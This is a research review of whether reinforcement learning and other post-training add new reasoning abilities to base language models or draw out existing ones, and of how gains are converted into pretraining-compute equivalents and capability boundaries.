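Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the one-attempt score on Omni-MATH, while the score for 256 attempts slowly fell. The claim that base models consistently win at large *k* (many attempts per problem) is a little too strong for these results. At 256 attempts, the trained model was about level with the base after 150 steps and fell behind only with further training. Three of the six algorithms tested also matched or slightly beat the base at 256 attempts. Over the last 300 steps, the one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, so the model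 was largely learning the particular problems it trained on.

On AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among the base's 23. The base also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself, though this evidence comes from only two problems.

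Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this kind of test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per problem. Random guessing would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting each problem right at least once, so it would get about 19 of 30 right. The team therefore removed the problems that the base could guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. In five of six clear cases, the base had produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

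Reinforcement learning may struggle to go beyond the base model's abilities because GRPO gets no signal from problems on which every attempt fails, and those are the ones the model can't yet solve.

### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested the elicitation view without changing the base model's weights. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes the model towards that kind of step.

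In the combined system, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the system identifies the kind of step the reasoning model is taking and steers the base toward the same kind of step. The table gives MATH-500 scores for some of the pairs. The ORZ models had only reinforcement learning, the R1 distillation learned from R1's answers, and QwQ had both supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning.

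| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's own score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| ORZ 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1 distillation 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ 32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and about 11 per cent for the others. The team concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. The 76 per cent average makes steering look more effective than it was, because it gives the smallest model's nine-point gap the same weight as the largest model's 35-point gap. For the 7B and 32B models, steering closed about half of the gap on the two harder tests.

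The directions mattered, because the steered model did worse than the plain base when the researchers replaced them with random ones. But the reasoning model decided when to intervene and what kind of step to prompt, so the base wasn't reasoning unaided. Knowing when to check a result is an ability too, and the base lacked it. Venhoff and colleagues also accept that the low figure for distilled models might reflect weaknesses in their method.

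A comparison of chains of thought supports the idea that training makes existing habits more common. Nyandwi and colleagues found that instruct models corrected themselves in 3 to 15 per cent of answers, compared with 21 to 55 per cent for reasoning models. Reasoning models also expressed doubt much more often, but the answers in which they did so were less likely to be correct. Some of the habits that reasoning training amplifies may contribute little to the gains from that training.

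### Where training does seem to add something

Distillation is the clearest exception to the elicitation view. Yue and colleagues tested a 7B Qwen mathematics model trained on R1's answers, and it stayed well ahead of its base at every *k* they tried. The base's pretraining compute did not limit the distilled model as the elicitation view predicts, because the model could also draw on what R1 had learned.

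Even a few examples from a stronger model may help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the team fine-tuned the model on them before starting reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models. On average, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Of the 538 problems the models had originally failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, because the trained models could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before.

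But their starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3 8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, while the Olmo team measured 74 per cent for the same model with thinking on. The test conditions, perhaps a short limit on answer length, probably held the models back, so some of the gain may come from learning to work within those conditions.

Longer reinforcement learning might also expand what a model can do without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study that concluded that long, carefully controlled runs do this. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite in their run, but it lasted only 450 steps, and they leave open whether more training could beat the base. R1-Zero kept improving on the hardest MATH problems throughout 10,400 steps. DeepSeek didn't publish V3-Base's scores with many attempts per problem, so it isn't clear whether the base could already solve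 those problems occasionally. Some gains in long runs also come from longer answers. When the token limit for *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) was doubled, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 55 to 62 per cent within 500 steps and then levelled off.

Supervised fine-tuning can also improve more than style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on 100 to 10,000 examples. On arithmetic word problems, formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, as *LIMA* would predict, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples. A Llama 3 8B model trained on *LIMA*'s 1,000 general examples solved 14.7 per cent of GSM8K, and one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5 per cent. GPT-4o, as judge, still preferred the *LIMA*-trained model's answers 84 per cent of the time. These results count against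 the strong form of the hypothesis. They are weaker evidence against elicitation in general, because extra examples could have made the model better at using methods it already knew.

The question is simpler for new facts, because fine-tuning can teach a model about events after its knowledge cutoff. Raghavendra and colleagues found that post-training on reasoning also made a model better at learning and using such facts.

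### Random rewards and remembered questions

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could raise a model's scores even when it rewarded answers at random. The best-known gains were on Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of math models. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the result seemed strong evidence that post-training brings out abilities the base already had. It could also be explained by test questions leaking into the training data.

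*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether models had already seen benchmark questions by showing them only the start of each one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of the text. Given the first 40 per cent, it completed 39 per cent of them, as well as 5 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. A model can hardly do this unless it has seen the questions. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba also acknowledges possible contamination in its report on the models, because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar.

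Contamination can't explain every such gain. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards also helped on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used saved copies of a 7B Olmo 2 model from different points in its pretraining. Even correct rewards barely helped the early copies. Correct rewards worked on later ones, but random rewards did little until midtraining began, after which they could produce large gains too.

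In one experiment, researchers compared a model at the end of its main pretraining stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, with a copy trained on a further 5 billion tokens of midtraining text. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had generated the answers, its score rose by an average of 13.7 points and the earlier copy's by 2.9. Midtraining had added about 0.13 per cent to the token count but greatly changed how the model responded to post-training, so even if pretraining sets a ceiling, FLOP can't measure it precisely.

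The gains from random rewards also varied widely between runs. In another version of the experiment, one run raised the later copy's score from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Someone has to know the right answers to pick the best run, so the highest scores overstate what random rewards achieve alone.

How much a model gains from training with uninformative or wrong rewards depends on the model and the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the paper's logic tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a study that reversed the rewards for some of the training questions. With 40 per cent of the rewards reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, close to the 75.9 per cent it reached with correct rewards. With half reversed, it did not learn. Llama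 3.1 8B collapsed with 30 per cent reversed.

Answer format can also make post-training appear to add abilities. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, which developers often claim reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with. Many scoring programs first look for a final answer inside a box, the usual notation in mathematics. The base models mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences, and reinforcement learning taught them to use the box. On four pairs of 7B models, these programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points. When Lyu scored the same answers with a program that could read both styles, the gain was 4.0 points. On a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

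The box makes little difference on mathematics tests, where both models nearly always use it. Test conditions still affect scores on these tests, as four measurements of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 show.

| Source | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Study described by Gupta and Joshi | 4.8 | 75.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | 17.7 | 24.0 |
| Yue and colleagues | 34.5 | 76.3 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | 63.9 | 87.6 |

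The second column should vary because the recipes differ, but the first column describes the same model on the same test and still ranges from 5 to 64 per cent. Differences in prompts, sampling settings and grading must account for that range. Much of the 71-point gain in the first study therefore probably came from the base failing to answer in the expected way. The comparison by Venhoff and colleagues, which showed a 24-point gain, is less vulnerable to this problem because a language model graded the full answers.

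### What is a rare success worth?

Yue and colleagues use pass@*k* to look for the limits of a model's reasoning, and say that it doesn't measure practical usefulness. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69 per cent within 256 attempts but only 10 per cent on the first. To benefit from the higher figure, a user would have to recognise the right answer among as many as 256. Majority voting doesn't solve this, because a rare correct answer usually loses the vote. For most users, then, a model that answers correctly the first time has gained a real ability, even if the base could occasionally have found the same answer.

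Pass@*k* is more meaningful when a program can check each attempt. Software tests can pick out the one working program in a hundred, and a hacker knows when an attack has succeeded. In these cases, reinforcement learning mostly saves run-time compute. If it raises the chance of success per attempt from 1 to 50 per cent, the average number of attempts needed falls from 100 to two. An attacker with an automatic check could get much of the same benefit from a weaker model by paying for more attempts. In laboratory work, checking a model's advice means running the experiment, so one correct answer among many wrong ones is much less useful.

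## How much extra pretraining would the same gain have taken?

R1 beat V3 by 41 points on AIME 2024 and by 12 on GPQA. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and neither figure shows how R1's extra training compares with pretraining a larger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such gains in a single unit, pretraining compute. They define this measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in four steps.

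1. Train a plain model with compute *C* and measure its score, *p*.
2. Measure the score, *p\**, of a model trained with the same compute *C* that also has the enhancement, such as instruction tuning.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* at which a plain model would reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If *C* is 10^24 FLOP and a plain model would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to catch up, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers train every model with the balance of parameters and tokens that gets the highest score from the available FLOP.

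### What the early techniques were worth

Davidson and colleagues used published results for 14 techniques to work out the gain and cost of each where the data allowed, and ran no experiments themselves. They counted anything that improves a model after pretraining as a technique, including prompts and agent programs that don't change the weights. The table shows some of the 14.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, share of pretraining | Run-time cost, multiple |
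|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language test; about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Agent program that searches through many attempts (LATS) | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 |
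| Second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | over 67 on two hard tests; about 5 on two easier ones | 10% | 1 |
| Learning from a stronger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Instruction tuning and human feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on raters' preferences; over 130 on three other tests; none on many | 0.31% | 1 |

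Most of the gains were equivalent to using more than 5 times as much pretraining compute, and many to more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. Techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or each time someone used the model.

Many of the figures begin with "over" because of how *C′* was found. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on arithmetic, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. A plain model would therefore have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's compute to match Toolformer. How much more is unknown, because the comparison included no plain model large enough to do so.

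When no smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain by fitting a straight line to the scores of plain models on a logarithmic compute scale. In one study of mathematics problems, about 200 times more pretraining compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the model that picks the solution raised it by 8. On the fitted line, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. The method becomes unreliable when the line extends far beyond the data. For Minerva with majority voting on MATH, it gives a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute, and Davidson and colleagues say some of these results look implausibly high.

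### Lower bounds that can still be too high

Several choices in the analysis push its lower-bound estimates up. The team kept the highest figure from the available comparisons on each test. The underlying papers probably favoured tests on which their own methods looked good. Some of the larger plain models also had a poor balance between size and training data. For example, Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on too few tokens for its size, so a better-balanced model could have matched its scores with less compute.

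Davidson and colleagues checked how much this mattered by re-estimating the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with a different family of models and mostly less mathematical tests. The gain had been over 9 on several tests with PaLM. On seven of the eight new tests it was between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger plain model scored below the smaller one. The figures in the table are therefore lower bounds only for the tests and models used to estimate them.

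The 3,900 for InstructGPT is the least trustworthy figure in the table. The team estimated that supervised fine-tuning improved raters' preference for the model more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and that reinforcement learning then improved it more than a 130-fold increase would have. They multiplied the two to get 3,900. They point out that the reinforcement learning had optimised for raters' preference.

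Multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several pretraining improvements separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the combined gain was only 7.9x. Davidson and colleagues suspect that post-training techniques overlap in the same way.

### Turning a score into compute

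Epoch AI applied the same idea to reasoning models in 2025. It collected training compute and benchmark scores for one developer's models and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, instead of a straight line to score against the logarithm of pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided that by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

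The arithmetic is simple if the sigmoid is a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, define

logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

On a logistic curve, the logit rises by the same amount, *b*, with every tenfold increase in compute. The compute-equivalent gain is then

10^((logit(*p\**) − logit(*p*)) / *b*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain model scores 50 per cent and its reasoning version 75 per cent. The logits are 0 and 1.10. If the slope *b* is 1.2 logits per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the gain equals 1.10 / 1.2 = 0.92 tenfold increases, or about 8 times the compute (10^0.92 ≈ 8).

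| Plain model's score | Reasoning model's score | Slope *b* | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.2 | about 8 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.8 | about 24 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.2 | about 68 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.8 | about 560 |

The same 25-point improvement is equivalent to 8 times the compute on one curve and 24 times on the other, so an error in the slope can change the estimate a great deal. The estimate is also sensitive to the score. If the reasoning model in the third row scored 92 per cent instead of 90, its gain at a slope of 1.2 would rise from 68 times the compute to 108 times.

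### About ten times, give or take a factor of ten

By Epoch AI's procedure, OpenAI would have had to pretrain GPT-4o with about nine times the compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond. The estimate for Claude is similar, at about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. But Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their counterparts.

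These figures come from the three tests with the most data: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME. The gain differed between tests, in no consistent order. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA.

The range of 1 to 100 means that a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could, after reasoning training, match a model without that training that was pretrained with anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. There may not be enough text to pretrain a model at the upper end. In that case, a gain of 100 is a way of expressing a score, and no developer could have chosen the larger run instead.

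### Where the estimates could go wrong

Epoch AI had to infer which models to pair. It treats GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor, and it bases the Claude comparison on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also tried pairing GPT-4o with o3, despite the doubt about o3's base. If a reasoning model has a newer base than the model it is paired with, the estimate counts gains from better pretraining as gains from reasoning training.

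Epoch AI could estimate the gain only where the shared base was uncertain, not for the families with published weights. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 certainly share a base, but Epoch AI had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve, so it produced no figure for them. It also had too few Qwen models, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model in the Llama family.

The curves are also usually too steep. A developer's later models tend to have better data and algorithms as well as more compute, so their scores rise faster than they would from compute alone. In the invented example, a slope of 1.2 gives a gain of 8, but if a third of that slope came from better data and algorithms, the true slope would be 0.8 and the true gain 24. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring this kind of progress could make its estimate of the gain from reasoning too low.

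A post-training update can change the baseline. OpenAI measured a seven-point drop in GPQA for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. At a slope of 1.2, that drop alone would multiply the compute-equivalent gain of any later model measured against that version by 1.7. Epoch AI used the same version as its baseline but found hardly any drop in its own tests, so the effect on its estimate should be small.

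The estimate also depends on the highest and lowest scores a benchmark allows. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that wrong answers in a benchmark's key can keep even a perfect model below 100 per cent, and that guessing scores about 25 per cent on multiple-choice questions with four options. If the highest possible score in the invented example were 95 per cent, the step from 50 to 90 at a slope of 1.2 would be worth about 210 times the compute instead of 68, because the reasoning model would be much closer to the maximum.

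The estimates also include the benefit of longer answers, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for about half of Claude's gain. Larger thinking budgets tended to give larger gains from the same weights, so a compute-equivalent gain applies to a model at one thinking budget. Models with the same score can also differ in running cost. A plain model with ten times the pretraining compute, trained with the best balance of model size and data, would have about three times the parameters and cost about three times as much per token, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it.

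### One unit for very different gains

More pretraining compute improves a model at nearly everything, so it looks like a general unit for measuring gains, but post-training is more selective. In Epoch AI's comparison across benchmarks, reasoning models were usually more than five percentage points ahead. On the tenth of benchmarks where they had essentially no lead, the compute-equivalent gain was about 1, meaning that almost no extra pretraining would have been needed to match them.

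Two of the weakest results were on GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location, and on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suggests that developers put less effort into locating photographs than into mathematics, and that models may be limited by how well they interpret images. It attributes the fiction result to the difficulty of checking answers. Neither explanation predicts the results reliably. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a model known for its writing.

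V3 and R1 show how much the gain can vary from test to test within a single pair of models. Putting their scores into the formula above with the invented slope of 1.2 gives an illustration rather than an estimate, because each test has its own slope.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Gain if the slope were 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 32 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 2.9 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 1.7 |
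| IFEval | 86.1 | 83.3 | 0.7 |

Equating R1 with a version of V3 pretrained on 32 times the compute is reasonable for its AIME score but very misleading for the model as a whole. That much extra pretraining would probably also have raised V3's SimpleQA score by much more than the five points R1 gained, because a larger model trained on more text usually knows more facts.

A scale built from many benchmarks reduces this problem. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

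σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The formula uses no information about training compute.

| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 |
| o3-mini (high setting) | 2.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 |
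| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (largest thinking budget) | 2.22 |

o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, or about 11 months of progress at the rate of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured for leading models. Claude's step is half as large, at 0.25. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI reached with a larger pretraining run, is 0.32 above GPT-4o.

This allows a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used, but suppose it pretrained GPT-4.5 with ten times the compute of GPT-4o, and that each tenfold increase adds the same number of units. Matching the step to o1 would then take about 39 times the compute, and matching Claude's step about 6 times. If GPT-4.5 used only five times the compute, the figures would be 13 and 3.5. All four fall within the range of 1 to 100. GPT-4.5 probably also had better data and algorithms than GPT-4o, in which case compute alone added less and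 all four figures should be higher.

Even the general scale hides differences between tasks. It places o3-mini well above GPT-4.5, yet GPT-4.5 did better in OpenAI's tests of virology troubleshooting and tacit laboratory knowledge. Ho and colleagues also found that, compared with what the scale predicted, Claude models did worse on GeoBench and Gemini models did better.

### Does the same factor hold for larger models?

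Many people multiply a model's training compute by an efficiency factor and call the product "effective compute". That works only if the factor is the same at every scale, so that on a chart the curve for models with the enhancement runs parallel to the curve for models without it.

If the curves aren't parallel, even the definition of the gain is ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one, but say one could equally ask how much less an enhanced model would need to match a plain one. Suppose that in the invented step from 50 to 75 per cent, post-training also steepens the curve, from 0.8 to 1.2. A plain model would need 24 times the compute to reach 75 per cent, while a post-trained model could reach 50 per cent with an eighth of the compute, so the gain is either 24 or 8 depending on the definition.

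Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the curves aren't parallel. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The more tokens a model had seen in pretraining, the more its score rose with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics. Shen and colleagues did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain, and their models were much smaller than commercial ones, but their result is inconsistent with a fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of training.

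The chess experiments also show that the amount of extra pretraining needed to match reinforcement learning depends on how capability is measured. Reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles that models solved in one attempt. For all but the smallest models, it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining often raised that share further than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. The compute-equivalent gain could therefore be large when measured on one attempt and close to 1 when measured on 16.

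Pretraining methods show scale dependence more clearly. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. They extrapolate to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Epoch AI had suggested that reasoning training was plausibly a larger advance than the transformer on the tests Epoch used, but whether that is true depends on the scale at which the transformer's gain is measured.

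Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on their results to argue that multiplying compute by an efficiency factor is the wrong model, because better algorithms may raise capabilities only if developers have enough compute to use them. It also suggests another explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because developers kept scaling up. In that case, research aimed at smaller models might have produced gains at small scale too.

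### What 2026 has added

Later research has questioned these estimates more than it has replaced them. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists three figures for post-training. Two are described above, and the post gives them as usually 5 to 30 times per technique for Davidson and colleagues and about 10 times for the early reasoning models. The third is Anthropic's estimate that post-training improves efficiency threefold each year, which the company calls informal and doesn't explain.

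The post's rough guess is that better algorithms and data, including post-training, cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It also warns that distillation can inflate such estimates, because the count leaves out the larger model's compute. The Orca figure in the table of early techniques has this problem, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote Orca's training examples.

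Another result suggests that the gain from reasoning has grown since o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures of ability. On three, which lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The newer models had new bases, more reinforcement learning and longer answers, so the faster trend can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain for post-training alone.

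According to Epoch AI's newsletter post, better estimates aren't available because developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

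## Does pretraining compute still predict what a base can become?

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same pretraining compute but are 41 points apart on AIME 2024, so pretraining compute can't predict the score of a particular finished model. It might still predict how high the best post-trained models on a base will score. Zhang et al. tested this on several thousand models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. On four of six tests, the best scores at a given level of compute barely changed over time, but on hard mathematics problems they kept rising.

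### Many models at the same level of compute

Until March 2025, Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its second version scored every model on the same six tests: IFEval, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, the hardest level of MATH, BBH and MuSR. BBH is a set of puzzles and language tasks on which earlier models did badly, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about short stories.

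Zhang and colleagues plotted each model's score against the pretraining compute of its base, which they estimated with the usual rule of six times the parameters times the tokens. Many of the models started from the same few bases. For example, 633 started from Meta's Llama 3 8B, so they have the same pretraining compute and form one vertical column on the chart. The height of the column shows how much scores can differ between models that share a base but have different post-training recipes.

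The team also ran the leaderboard's software on about 2,400 open models that it had not covered. Some of them, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, came out after the leaderboard closed.

### How to draw a ceiling

A capability boundary is the score that only the best few per cent of post-trained models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues set the share at 2 per cent. The single best score would be a less reliable boundary, because the best of 600 models will usually outscore the best of ten even if nobody has found a better method, and because one odd model can set the record. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 per cent on MATH Level 5, while the next best model on that base scored 8 per cent. The team didn't investigate why, but notes that other people can usually reproduce a real improvement in their own models.

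The team placed the line by minimizing a penalty, to which each model adds 0.98 for every point it sits above the line or 0.02 for every point below. Suppose 100 models share a base and five of them are above the line. Raising the line by one point removes 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 from the penalty and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the line should go up. When only two models remain above it, both amounts are 1.96, and the line stops there.

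The line itself is an S-shaped curve:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* σ(*a* + *βz*)

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute and σ is the sigmoid function. The curve starts at *y*₀, rises by at most *L*, and can't fall as compute grows, because the team requires *β* to be zero or more. The team kept this curve because a more flexible one fitted the data about equally well.

### Does the line hold for later models?

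The team divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many models in the next period scored above it. If post-training had not improved what a given amount of compute could achieve, about 2 per cent of the later models should have scored above the boundary.

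The boundaries in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The last column comes from *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*, a page of an independent reanalysis that reimplemented the method from the paper's equations.

| Test | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP, per cent | Later models above the earlier boundary, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8 | 2.6 |
| BBH | 70.0 | 0.8 |
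| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9 | 4.8 |
| MuSR | 53.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 0.4 |

On MATH Level 5, too many later models beat the earlier boundary for it to hold in any of the three comparisons. On IFEval, this happened mainly in the first comparison, and almost no later model beat the boundary in the third. The boundaries for the other four benchmarks held in all three comparisons.

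The paper's standard for stability, an error of less than two percentage points, is easier to meet than it sounds. If 2 per cent of models should be above the line, having too few above it can't produce an error of more than two points, even when no later model reaches the line. The count can therefore detect a rising boundary but not a falling one. But a second measure, the average penalty on later models, was also steady on these four tests.

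The lines are probably a little too high as well. To make the fitting easier, the team smoothed the corner of the penalty, which pushes the line up with their settings. If every model at one level of compute had the same score, the best-fitting line would run almost eight points above them. The effect is smaller when scores are spread out, but in the reanalysis far fewer than 2 per cent of models were above the line on the four stable tests, even in the period used to fit it. A small improvement in the best models could have stayed below such a line and gone unnoticed.

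The rise on MATH Level 5 is harder to dismiss. In the reanalysis, randomly assigning models to periods removed most of the difference between the drifting and stable tests, so the difference depends on time. The exact significance level is less trustworthy because the calculation treats models as independent, although those with the same base tend to score alike.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, the overview of the same reanalysis, reports that all six boundaries at 10^24 FLOP matched the paper's to within 0.05 percentage points. This confirms the arithmetic, but the reanalysis used the published scores and did not rerun any models.

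Knowing a base's compute improves prediction only moderately. For later models, the average penalty was 21 per cent lower with the S-shaped curve than with a flat line that ignores compute.

### A base's own score is a worse guide

Developers could also try to predict a base's potential by testing the base itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores rise with pretraining compute much more regularly than raw base scores do. A raw base often scores lower than one pretrained with less compute.

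Part of that difference arises because a base has only one score, which depends on its developer's data and on how well the prompt suits it. The upper edge summarises many models, so these effects tend to even out. The result still supports using compute to estimate what the best recipes will reach, but it doesn't prove that post-training makes models more predictable.

With models ordered by parameter count instead of compute, larger bases scored no better than smaller ones on MuSR, but post-trained versions of the larger bases scored higher than those of the smaller ones. Testing only the bases would have missed this advantage of size.

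How much post-training adds depends on the task. Bases already score close to the boundary for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but they score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval at every level of compute the team examined. V3's gains over its base followed the same pattern.

### Hooker's case against scale

The AI researcher Sara Hooker is more sceptical about compute. In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. According to Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that such cases follow a systematic trend.

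These examples compare parameter counts, not compute. By the usual rule, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while a 176-billion-parameter model trained on half a trillion tokens takes 5.3 × 10^23. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used more pretraining compute.

Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's analysis and concluded that the answer depends on the task. They estimated the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model at the earliest and latest dates in their data.

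| Test | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3 per cent | 94 per cent |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 per cent | 52 per cent |

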